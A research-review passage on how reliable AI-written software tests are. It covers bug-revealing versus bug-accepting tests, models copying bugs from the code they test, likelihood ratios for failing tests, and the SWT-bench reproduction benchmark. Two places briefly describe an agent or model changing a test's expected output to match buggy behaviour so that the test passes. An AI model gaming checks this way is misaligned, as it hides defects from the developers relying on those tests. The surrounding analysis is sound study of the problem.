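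### Writing a test for a program known to be wrong

A validity rate covers all the tests a model writes, most of which don't target a particular bug. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied the more specific task of writing one test that exposes a bug in a given program.

Researchers collected 173 faulty programs that AI models had written for 76 contest problems. The bugs were fairly subtle. Every program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its problem, and half passed at least 71%. They left out programs that crashed, because a crash is easy to notice. Typical bugs were a missing special case, a wrong condition or a count that was off by one. The reference version for each problem was a human contestant's program that passed every official test.

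Each of 12 models received the problem and the faulty program, together with the information that it contained a bug. The model then had to supply an input and an expected output. Bansal and colleagues scored the result on four measures:

| Measure | Condition | Average of 12 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validity | The input obeys the problem's rules | 86.4% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
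| Correct output | The input is valid and the expected output matches the reference version's | 78.1% | 80.4% | 69.4% |
| Discriminating input | The input is valid and the two programs give different results | 63.8% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| Discriminating test | The input discriminates and the expected output is correct | 61.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |

A discriminating test is the same as a bug-revealing test. To check the first condition, the researchers used a small AI-written program for each problem. They made sure that it accepted every official input, but it might still have accepted some invalid ones.

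Dividing the second row by the first gives the accuracy of the expected outputs on valid inputs. The average is 90%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95%. Liang and colleagues measured 28% to 59%, also on contest problems, but Bansal and colleagues used much stronger models and had them reason at length.

The same figures give a minimum for the share of failing tests that were genuine. Out of 100 tests with the average results:

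| Kind of test | Number | Result on the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input, correct output, exposes the bug | 61.3 | Fails |
| Valid input, correct output, misses the bug | 16.8 | Passes |
| Valid input, wrong output | 8.3 | Fails, unless the program makes the same mistake |
| Invalid input | 13.6 | May fail or pass |

At most 61.3 + 8.3 + 13.6 = 83.2 of these tests fail, so at least 61.3 / 83.2, or 74%, of the failures are genuine. For Claude Opus 4.6 the minimum is 80%, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it is 46%. Invalid inputs cause much of the uncertainty. Removing them first would raise the average minimum to 88% and the minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 to 95%.

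On average, the models had more trouble finding an input that exposed the bug than predicting the right output. Of all tests, 22.6% had a valid input that failed to expose the bug, while 8.3% had a valid input and a wrong expected output. For `lower_median`, a model has no reason to choose `[3, 1, 2]` over `[1, 2, 3]` until it notices the missing sort. Once it has chosen the input, it can easily work out that the answer is 2.

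This varied by model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the two numbers were 57.8 and 20.2. For Claude Opus 4.6 they were 4.6 and 4.0, and its most common fault was an invalid input.

The expected output was also correct more often for inputs that exposed the bug (96%) than for other valid inputs (about three-quarters). Finding an input that exposes the bug presumably requires understanding the problem, which helps in predicting the output too.

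In a second experiment, the models had to decide whether the program was faulty before writing a test. They called 71% of the programs faulty and produced a bug-revealing test for 50%. On valid inputs, their expected outputs were correct 84% of the time, down from 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 95%, while GPT-5 nano fell from 89% to 56%. Letting the models decline to write a test removed some bad tests, and the minimum share of genuine failures for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 80% to 91%. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

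All 173 programs were defective, so a model that called every program faulty would have scored perfectly on deciding which were faulty. These results therefore don't give f, the false-alarm rate on correct code. We also can't estimate f by assuming that 10% of outputs would be wrong on correct code too. A correct program has no input that exposes a bug, so a model required to write a failing test for it can do so only by making a mistake.

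### Triggering a fault and detecting it

A test's input and its expected output can fail separately. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the correct program give different outputs on the test's input. It detects the fault if it triggers it and the faulty program's output differs from the expected output.

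Tests 1 and 5 for `lower_median` both use the input `[3, 1, 2]`, which triggers the missing-sort bug, but only test 1 detects it.

Detection doesn't require a correct expected output, so it is a weaker condition than being bug-revealing. The test that expected 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` counts as detecting the missing sort, although it is a false alarm.

Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty Python programs from five models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered. They assembled sets of AI-written tests using three standard criteria, such as running every line of the code. On average, these sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%.

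In *VIBEPASS*, by contrast, models gave the correct expected output for nearly every input that exposed a bug. They had a description of the problem and knew that the program was faulty. The models that wrote Hamidi and colleagues' tests worked from the faulty code and weren't told it was faulty. Models in that position tend to use the code's actual output as the expected output.

To reduce this effect, Hamidi and colleagues kept the inputs that triggered faults and had a model write new expected outputs from the description, without seeing the code. In the best case, for GPT-5 mini's programs on BigCodeBench, the share of faults detected rose from 1% to 29%. Most faults still went undetected, even though the original tests had triggered 77% of them.

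The gains appeared only in sets of tests chosen by one of the three criteria. Detection rates for the other two did not change. Hamidi and colleagues' explanation is that the procedure changes only the expected outputs, not the inputs, but that is also true of the sets that improved, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A low detection rate is different from a high false-alarm rate, because a test that triggers a fault without detecting it passes and produces no bug report. Hamidi and colleagues' results show that AI-written tests can miss many bugs, but not how far to trust a test that fails.

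## Tests written from the code under test: copied bugs and false alarms

The models in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment wrote their tests from faulty code, and very few of the tests detected the faults. Writing tests from the code is common. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews methods for generating oracles, and 75% of them put the program under test in the prompt, while only 30% include a specification. If the program has a bug and the model has no other description of the intended behaviour, the model has to guess which parts of the code are correct.

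### Why a model copies the bug

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real bug from Apache Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. The method `StringUtils.equals` should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java has several types of object that hold text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the method accepts any of them. Leaving aside missing values, the defective version does this:

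```java
return cs1.equals(cs2);
```

The line uses the first object's own comparison method. A `String` equals only another `String`, so comparing "abc" with a `StringBuilder` that contains "abc" gives false. According to Java's documentation, quoted in a report on Apache's bug tracker, the result of comparing two such text objects is in general undefined. mbenson (2012) fixed the method in *Revision 1234915*, explaining that it "relies on undefined behavior". The fixed version compares the characters themselves.

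A language model that saw the defective version wrote a test that amounts to this:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The test passes on the defective code and fails on the repaired code, so it is a bug-accepting test. With `assertTrue` in place of `assertFalse`, it would reveal the bug. The model chose an input that triggers the bug and correctly predicted the code's result, but it wrote the assertion as if that result were intended. The mistake is understandable, since some programmers do want a comparison to treat values of different types as different.

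A model can work out a test's expected output by tracing the code, or by inferring the intention from names, comments and convention. Tracing gives a definite answer for every input, but the intention can remain unclear, since a name such as `equals` doesn't settle whether types matter. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four models on code from 24 Java projects, with and without artificial faults. The models' expected results mainly followed what the code did. Performance was up to 15.4% higher when the tests used developers' own names instead of machine-made ones, presumably because meaningful names indicate something about what the code is meant to do.

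Zhao and colleagues found traces of the same tendency in the probabilities that models assign to text. A language model writes in short fragments called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The researchers had three open models score existing tests by their average log probability per token, first with the buggy code as context and then with the fixed code. To avoid favouritism, no model scored tests by a model from its own developer. DeepSeek-V3's scores were typical:

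| Context | Bug-accepting tests | Bug-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | −1.21 | −1.30 |
| Fixed code | −1.31 | −1.23 |

Numbers closer to zero mean more probable text, so the preference reverses when the code changes. Over a test of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.10 per token makes the whole text about 22,000 times more probable (e¹⁰, assuming natural logarithms).

Copying also affects what a failing test means. If a model traces the code correctly and uses the result as the expected value, the test passes. The test fails only if the expected value or setup departs from the code, either because the model followed the intended behaviour instead or because it made a mistake, such as misreading a line or setting up an object badly. Copying from defective code therefore produces fewer genuine failures, but the model makes its own mistakes as often as before.

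### The first measurement

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. They used 470 small programming problems from three public collections, each with a correct solution and an incorrect one written by a language model. Eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote tests from five kinds of prompt. The table shows averages over the three collections. The last column is the share of incorrect programs in which at least one valid test exposed the bug.

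| What the model saw | Valid tests | Bugs exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Incorrect code only | 47% | 42% |

With incorrect code in the prompt, only 47% of the tests were valid, whether or not the model also had the description. Adding the description did help the tests expose more bugs, but leaving the incorrect code out worked better on both measures. (Llama 3's results for the two prompts with incorrect code are identical to the decimal in all three collections, which looks like a clerical error. The other ten models show much the same pattern.)

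Models copied less from their own code. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered test validity by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it.

To measure copying directly, Huang and colleagues counted the tests that passed on the incorrect program. Tests written from that program passed 34.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for tests written from the correct program. Zhao and colleagues object to this count because about 94% of the passing tests in their own data had merely missed the bug, not copied it.

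Huang and colleagues found that, on average, 47 of every 100 tests written from incorrect code alone were valid and 35 passed on the incorrect program. These averages don't show how many of the passing tests were valid. If all 35 were valid, none accepted the bug and the other 12 valid tests revealed it. If none of the 35 were valid, all of them accepted the bug and the 47 valid tests revealed it. The true numbers lie between these extremes, and narrowing the range requires each test's result on both the correct and incorrect programs.

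The 94% may not apply to Huang and colleagues' programs, because their bugs were much easier to trigger. Of the tests written from correct code, 62.3% passed on the correct program and 26.3% on the incorrect one. At least 36 of every 62 valid tests (58%) therefore revealed the bug. The same calculation for Zhao and colleagues' data gives 14%. When a bug affects most inputs, fewer tests miss it, so a larger share of the tests that pass on the incorrect program may pass because they copy the bug.

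Huang and colleagues also tried 993 tasks from real Python projects, but kept only the 41 for which the models produced some correct tests. They report that bug detection on these fell by 47%, from 13.5% to 7.1%, when the models wrote tests from incorrect code. A bug counted as found only if every test in the set was valid. When any valid test could count, detection fell much less, from 35.3% to 31.0%.

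### Running every test on both versions

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and GPT-4.1, on 318 Java methods with known bugs from all 17 projects in Defects4J. Two models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 configurations. The prompt contained the method and some surrounding code, such as the class's other methods and fields, but no specification. On average, a configuration wrote about 11 tests per method from the buggy version and about 11 more from the fixed version. The researchers then ran each test on both versions.

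The table gives average results as shares of all the tests the models wrote. The rows for tests that revealed or accepted the bug contain reported figures. The rest combines reported figures with some subtraction.

| Result of the test | Written from buggy code | Written from fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the bug | 2.98% | 8.51% |
| Accepts the bug | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Fails on both versions | 16.36% | 15.69% |
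| Passes on both versions | about 58% | about 54% |
| Doesn't compile | about 19% | 21.30% |

The two prompts differed only in which version of the method they included, so the buggy lines caused the difference between the columns. They made bug-accepting tests about eight times as common and reduced bug-revealing tests by almost two-thirds. The share of tests that failed on both versions hardly changed. Those failures are mostly due to mistakes that the model makes whether the code is right or wrong.

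On average, a configuration produced tests that revealed the bug in 45 of the 318 methods and tests that treated it as correct behavior in 62. If a developer kept the tests and later fixed the bug, the fix would therefore make at least one test fail in about a fifth of the methods.

Given buggy code, reasoning models wrote more tests that accepted the bug than other models did (4.6% against 2.9%) and fewer that revealed it (2.5% against 3.5%). Given fixed code, they did better than the others. Across the 13 configurations, models that wrote more bug-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write more bug-accepting tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better also reproduces its behaviour more faithfully, including the bugs. Huang and colleagues, however, had found no strong relationship between a model's skill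 at writing code and how much incorrect code harmed its tests. Thirteen related configurations are too few to settle the question, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a more capable model copies fewer bugs.

### What one failing test is worth

Zhao and colleagues don't calculate how strongly a failure indicates a defect, but their figures allow it. For one test picked at random:

```
fails on buggy code:        2.98% + 16.36% = 19.34%
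share that reveals the bug: 2.98 / 19.34   = 15%

fails on correct code:      37.45% − 21.30% = 16.15%
likelihood ratio:           19.34 / 16.15   = 1.2
```

The 37.45% in the third line is the reported false-alarm rate for tests written from fixed code, and the 21.30% is the share that didn't compile. A reader of a bug report presumably wouldn't accept a compilation error as evidence, so the calculation excludes those tests.

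The calculation works only if the percentages are shares of the same total. The 2.98% is a share of all tests written. The false-alarm rate must also be a share of all tests and include those that don't compile, because this leaves 62.55% that pass on the fixed code, close to the 62% that pass on buggy code in the other half of the experiment. If the rate excluded compilation failures, only about 41% would pass.

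Zhao and colleagues don't say what the 16.36% is a percentage of. If it counts only the tests that compile, it is about 12.6% of all tests. In that case, about 19% of the failing tests revealed the bug, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.0.

Their raw counts can be used instead of that figure. On average, 2,181 of 3,541 tests written from buggy code passed on it, so 38.4% did not pass. If 21.3% failed to compile, as with the fixed code, then 17.1% failed after compiling. On that assumption, about 17% of these failures revealed the bug, and the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Whichever calculation is used, between 15% and 19% of the failures were genuine, and a failure was at most slightly more common on buggy code than on correct code.

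With a ratio of 1.2, a failing test raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 12%, but it has only about a 2% chance of exposing one. Suppose an AI system writes one test from the code of each of 1,000 programs, 100 of them defective. About 19 of the defective programs and 145 of the correct ones fail their tests. Only 3 of these roughly 164 failures reveal a bug.

The number of failing tests doesn't separate correct methods from buggy ones either. With about 11 tests per method, correct methods had 1.8 failing tests on average and buggy ones had 2.2.

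Every model had this problem. If the 16.36% and the corresponding figure for each model are shares of all tests, the proportion of failures that revealed the bug ranges from 11% for Qwen3-Plus to 21% for Grok-4. The likelihood ratio ranges from 0.9 for o4-mini to 1.4 for DeepSeek-R1.

Copying accounts for only part of this weakness. If the models had never seen the bug and had written their tests from the fixed version, 8.51% of the tests would reveal the bug when run on the buggy version, and 15.69% would fail on both versions. The share of failures that were genuine would rise from 15% to 35%, and the likelihood ratio from 1.2 to 1.5, but about two failures in three would still be false alarms.

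Huang and colleagues' averages give a somewhat higher ratio for tests written from code alone. When run on the programs they were written from, 65.2% of tests failed for incorrect programs and 37.7% for correct ones, a ratio of 1.7. The models were older, so the difference probably comes from the programs, which were short and had bugs that affected more inputs.

### Replacing the code with a generated description

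Because the buggy code misleads the model, Zhao and colleagues had it write tests without seeing the method. They first asked the model to describe what the method was meant to do, without quoting the code. The model then wrote tests from this description and the method's surroundings. This is specification-based prompting, although the same model wrote the specification from the buggy code.

In a more elaborate version, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, such as checks for empty input. It then described how the method would behave with those problems fixed. The table compares both versions with several alternatives.

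| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests accepting the bug | Tests revealing the bug | Methods whose bug was revealed (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 3.84% | 2.98% | 45 |
| Code, with an instruction to look for mistakes first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 54 |
| Code and simple description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 52 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 55 |
| Simple description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 73 |
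| Description written after looking for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% | 87 |

The gain came from replacing the code with a description. Adding a description alongside the code made little difference, and neither did telling the models to look for mistakes first. Removing the code without replacing it revealed bugs in slightly more methods than showing it did, but the models then had to guess the behaviour. Only 57% of those tests passed on either version, compared with 81% of tests written from the simple description.

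One of the bugs was in a method that puts text into a web page. The buggy version doesn't escape the text, so it leaves in characters that a browser could mistake for formatting or commands. The simple description said that the text "should be properly escaped", but left this to the caller. The resulting tests accepted the bug three times and never revealed it. After looking for missing safeguards, the model wrote that the method itself does the escaping, and five tests revealed the bug.

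Two people read all 636 descriptions that two of the models had written in the more elaborate way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions preserved the original bug in 15% of cases and gave the correct behaviour in 62%, compared with 21% and 47% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The rest did neither. Gemini's tests revealed the bug for 80 of its 198 correct descriptions (40%) and for 17% of the others. When the description was correct but the tests didn't reveal the bug, they presumably never used an input that triggers it, or failed for some other reason.

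The description also reduced copying when the models could revise their tests. In a further experiment, each model received the error message when a test failed to run and tried again, for three rounds. The average model gained 18 bug-revealing tests and 32 bug-accepting ones when it worked from buggy code, compared with 36 and 18 when it worked from the description.

When the model looks for mistakes, it sometimes corrects something that wasn't wrong. The share of tests failing on both versions rose from 16.36% to 18.15%. Of the failures on buggy code, 4.98 / (4.98 + 18.15), or 22%, were genuine. The share is the same with the simple description, so looking for mistakes found more bugs but didn't make an individual failure more likely to be genuine.

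On correct code, the false-alarm rate with descriptions was 39.04%, made up of 20.10% that didn't compile and 18.94% that compiled but failed. Zhao and colleagues don't say which kind of description they used here. The likelihood ratio is 1.2 (23.13 / 18.94) if it was the elaborate kind, the same as for tests written from code, and 1.1 if it was the simple kind. The method nearly doubled the number of bugs found, but it made a single failing test almost no better as evidence that the code is defective, because the descriptions didn't reduce false alarms.

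### Artificial faults in three large Python projects

Results from October 2026 with a different model are similar. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) introduced faults into three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, by making small changes to their code. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but a language model could write a test for. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote one test for each faulty version, without seeing the original.

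| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Accepts the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Share of failing tests that reveal the fault | 14% | 11% | 11% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is close to the 15% from Zhao and colleagues' data. But the failing tests in this experiment are an unusual selection, because the model had up to six attempts to make each test pass on the faulty code, and only those that still failed were counted. The model may have turned some genuine failures into tests that accept the bug. Everyday tools also discard the remaining failures, and Mathews and Nagappan (2024) criticise this design in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. Charoosaei and colleagues also had no tests written from correct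 code, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from their data.

Some of the model's tests accepted even behaviour that makes little sense. One artificial fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing component, so ordinary calls to the function caused an error, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test that required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the bug-accepting tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the bug-revealing ones.

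Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the bug-accepting tests through later changes to each project. By the end, 83% to 91% of them still accepted the bug, and most of the others had dropped out because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines. A developer who fixes such a bug gets a failing test, and that failure is evidence that the new code is right. To interpret the failure correctly, the developer has to know that a model wrote the test from the old code.

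### Why tests written from a specification do better

Other experiments have given much stronger results. In *VIBEPASS*, at least 74% of the failures were genuine on average, and Li and colleagues' figures for the best agent's sets of tests give a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. The models in those experiments were told what the program should do, whereas the model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had to infer the intention from the code and its surroundings. Even a model that reasons perfectly can't always do this. For example, nothing in the defective `StringUtils.equals` rules out a strict comparison.

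The programs also differ. A contest program takes some input and returns an answer, so a test needs little more than an input and an expected answer. A test for a method in a large Java project often has to construct several objects and put them in the right state first, and a mistake in this set-up can make the test fail. Zhao and colleagues describe the tests that fail on both versions as asserting invented behaviour, but some of these tests may have correct expected outputs and a faulty set-up.

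In the main experiment, the models couldn't run anything before submitting their tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, lists missing execution feedback, incomplete context and ambiguous specifications as causes of wrong assertions. An agent that can run its tests would notice a badly constructed object, but it would also notice when its expected output differs from the actual output, and might change the expected output to match a bug.

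The models in the main experiment date from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes when they have a good specification. It is unclear how much newer models improve when they have only buggy code. Better reading of the code should reduce false alarms, but if Zhao and colleagues are right about reasoning models, it could also lead models to copy more bugs into their tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so the results from October 2026 are weak evidence about the strongest models.

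Nearly all older studies gave the models correct code, so they can't fill the gap. The companion study *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) lists 16 evaluations, of which only Huang and colleagues' used buggy code. Many of the others judged tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a buggy line and still accept the bug. In the companion study, coverage gave some indication of a model's ability to find bugs when the code it saw was correct, but was not reliable when the code could be buggy.

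The numbers themselves also measure different things:

| | What counts as a failure | Programs tested | What the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One test fails | Buggy and fixed versions | The code, with no hint of a bug |
| *VIBEPASS* | One test fails | Only faulty programs | The problem, the code and the fact that it was faulty |
| Li and colleagues | Any test in a set fails | Correct and incorrect programs | The task |

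The ratios of 2.9 and 1.2 therefore don't measure the same quantity, and *VIBEPASS* gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the 16%. Its models also wrote tests aimed at a known bug, while most of the tests in Zhao and colleagues' data checked ordinary behaviour. Only 14% of the valid tests written from fixed code used an input that reveals the bug.

Defects4J consists of old, public bugs, so their repairs may be in the models' training data. This would make the intended behaviour easier for the models to identify, and results on a company's private code could be worse.

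The studies differ in all these ways at once, so the size of the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Huang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a specification, because they changed the prompt while keeping the models and problems the same. Replacing the incorrect code with a written description raised the share of valid tests from 47% to 72% and the share of bugs exposed from 42% to 69%.

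## Reproducing reported bugs: SWT-bench and the fail-to-pass criterion

A bug report gives a model a user's account of what went wrong and, usually, of what should have happened instead, which defective code can't provide. A reproduction test is a test that demonstrates a reported bug. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced SWT-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems write such tests.

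Mündler and colleagues built SWT-bench from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, in which an AI system has to repair real bugs in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular projects. Each selected pull request had been accepted by the developers, resolved a reported issue, changed at least one test file, and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Mündler and colleagues removed 311 tasks whose tests gave unreliable results even with the developers' fix in place, which left 1,983.

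SWE-bench asks for a fix and checks it with the developers' tests. SWT-bench asks for tests and checks them with the developers' fix:

1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it was before the fix.
2. It writes one or more tests and adds them to the project.
3. The benchmark runs the tests on the old code.
4. It applies the developers' fix, which the AI system never sees, and runs the tests again.

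A test is fail-to-pass if it fails in step 3 and passes in step 4. To solve the task, the AI system must write at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that fails after the fix.

The average issue is 318 words long, while the average project has about 1,560 files and 337,000 lines of code. The system therefore has to find the relevant code and learn how the project runs its tests before it can write a new test.

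Researchers mostly use smaller versions of SWT-bench. SWT-bench Lite has 276 tasks. SWT-bench Verified comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. TDD-Bench Verified uses 449 of the same 500. TDD-Bench runs only the tests that the AI system added or changed, whereas SWT-bench runs every test in the affected files, but the results are similar. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that scored 37.0% on both.

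Two benchmarks go beyond Python. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) introduced TDD-Bench-Java, which has 250 tasks. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,963 tasks in eight languages.

### What the criterion rules out and lets through

A fail-to-pass test is a bug-revealing test that uses the developers' fix as the reference version, so only test 1 of the five for `lower_median` meets the criterion.

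The criterion lets through tests that accept wrong repairs. This test for `lower_median` checks only that the known wrong answer has gone:

```python
self.assertNotEqual(lower_median([3, 1, 2]), 1)
```

This test fails on the defective code, which returns 1, and passes on the corrected code, which returns 2. It is as good as test 1 as evidence that the old code is defective, because 1 is the wrong answer. It is much worse evidence that a repair works, because it would also pass on a function that returned 3.

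*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) calls such tests lax and gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. One AI-written test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text. The test passed with the developers' fix, but also with an incorrect one that hid the problem by rearranging the formula.

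To measure laxness, the researchers had a model write plausible but wrong variants of each of the developers' fixes. They called a fail-to-pass test lax if at least 20.2% of the variants passed it but failed the developers' test. They chose this threshold to split the 1,104 fail-to-pass tests in half. Then they gave the tests to a repair agent, an AI system that edits and runs code by itself, and compared its fixes with those it had produced without the tests.

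| Test given to the agent | Correct fixes without the test | Correct fixes with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass and strict | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Fail-to-pass but lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Not fail-to-pass | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Only the strict tests helped. Tests that missed the criterion did some harm, presumably because the agent tried to satisfy them.

A fail-to-pass test can also be too strict. Ahmed and Shinnar give an example from Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data. A user complained that a method sometimes returned `null` and sometimes an empty array for the same empty text, and said it wasn't clear which was right. The developers' test required an empty array both times. The AI-written test required both calls to return the same array object. The developers' fix happened to do this, so the AI-written test was fail-to-pass, but that test would reject an equally good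 fix that made a new empty array for each call. A test that expected `null` both times would not have been fail-to-pass, although nothing in the user's report ruled out that behavior.

Some fail-to-pass tests don't reveal a bug. If the developers' change adds a new function, a test that calls the function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet. In Java, such a test doesn't compile, and TDD-Bench-Java counts the compilation error as a failure. Ahmed and Shinnar had a model classify the benchmark's issues, and it labelled 29.2% of them requests for new features. A failing test for one of these only confirms that the requested feature is missing.

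### How often a failing test captured the reported bug

SWT-bench's headline score is the share of tasks solved. A system can lose points because its tests never fail or because they fail for the wrong reason, and only the second is misleading. Mündler and colleagues also report how often a system wrote at least one test that failed on the old code, and how often at least one was fail-to-pass. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough measure of how far to trust a failure.

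The table shows results on Lite with GPT-4. LIBRO is a system designed to write reproduction tests, while Aider, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent are coding agents that the researchers instructed to write tests instead of fixes.

| Method | A test failed on the old code | A test was fail-to-pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, standard format for code changes | 38.8% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Single prompt, more forgiving format | 55.4% | 10.1% | 18% |
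| AutoCodeRover | 43.8% | 9.1% | 21% |
| LIBRO | 60.1% | 15.2% | 25% |
| Aider | 57.6% | 17.0% | 30% |
| SWE-agent | 48.2% | 16.7% | 35% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41% |

Even with the best method, most tests that failed on the buggy code still failed after the developers fixed the reported bug, so the failures may have had nothing to do with it. LIBRO writes several tests, runs them and picks the one whose error most resembles the issue. It produced failing tests most often, but only a quarter of them passed after the fix. Telling SWE-agent to run its tests before submitting them made failing tests slightly rarer and more likely to pass after the fix.

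These ratios count tasks, not individual tests. If a system writes three failing tests for a task and one is fail-to-pass, the task counts in both columns, although two of the three failures are false alarms.

Recent models do far better. Kusama and colleagues report the same measures for a sample of 340 tasks from their eight-language benchmark. The table shows some of the 12 combinations they tried. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, Codex is OpenAI's, and MOpenHands is a version of the open-source agent OpenHands that supports several programming languages.

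| Agent and model | A test failed on the old code | A test was fail-to-pass | Ratio | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 89% | 65.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82% | 56.5% |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3% | 69.4% | 81% | 57.9% |
| MOpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.8% | 64.7% | 77% | 55.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.9% | 59.7% | 74% | 51.2% |
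| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.8% | 53.2% | 65% | 43.5% |

The tasks differ from those in Lite, so the rise from 41% to 89% doesn't measure progress exactly. The rise probably understates progress, since Python was easier than the average language for every combination. Claude Opus 5 solved 82.5% of the Python tasks but only 52.5% of those in C++.

The last column is lower than the fail-to-pass column because a task counts as unsolved if even one test still fails after the fix. For Claude Opus 5, the difference is 14 percentage points. Of the tasks in which at least one of its tests failed on the old code, 73% were solved, so every failure was genuine. In another 16%, at least one failure was genuine but another test failed after the fix. In the remaining 11%, no failure was genuine. A person who picks one failing test from a set can therefore pick a false alarm even if another test in the set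 captures the bug.

The best score on Lite in the original SWT-bench paper was 18.5%. By March 2026, the SWT-Bench leaderboard listed IBM's e-Otter++ at 52.5% and Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen at 89.1%. These two scores aren't directly comparable because DevstralTestGen appears to be ranked separately, among systems that write stand-alone scripts instead of tests in the project's own testing framework. On Verified, LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) reported a score of 84%, up from the OpenHands team's previous record of 75.8%. LogicStar, which helped develop the benchmark, combined several agents and models that revised code and tests together.

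### How AssertFlip and e-Otter++ write their tests

AssertFlip, from the University of Waterloo, has a model plan a test for the reported bug and write a version that passes on the old code. The system then reverses the assertion, so that the test fails, and has a model review the result (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026, *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*).

For `lower_median`, the passing version could be test 5, which expects 1 for `[3, 1, 2]`. Reversing it gives the `assertNotEqual` test above. Because the first version passed, the imports work and the function runs, so the final test can't fail for the reason test 4 does. The approach also benefits from a model's tendency to copy what the code does, since the first draft is supposed to describe the wrong behaviour.

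The reversal alone is not evidence of a bug, because reversing any passing assertion makes it fail. If the first version had expected 2 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, which is correct, the reversed test would fail on correct code. AssertFlip works only if the model picked behaviour that is wrong. It may also produce lax tests, since a reversed assertion can rule out one wrong answer without requiring the right one.

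e-Otter++ puts more work into revising and choosing tests. One model finds the relevant files and functions, plans a test and writes it without running anything. The system runs the test on the old code and shows the output to a second model, the critic, which decides whether the test fails for the reason given in the issue. If it doesn't, the critic points out the line that probably went wrong and asks for any functions it wants to see, and a model rewrites the test. The cycle can repeat up to ten times.

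Ahmed and colleagues tested how reliable GPT-4o was as the critic. Of 449 first drafts, 141 (31%) were fail-to-pass. The critic accepted 176 drafts, and 127 of those (72%) were fail-to-pass. It was less good at recognising the developers' own tests, rejecting 128 of the 449 (29%) even though all of them are fail-to-pass.

The system writes ten tests for each issue. It varies the model's input, for example by hiding some of the code, simplifying the issue's language, removing the issue's code snippets or adding a draft fix to the issue. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at least one of the ten tests was fail-to-pass in 71.7% of the TDD-Bench Verified tasks.

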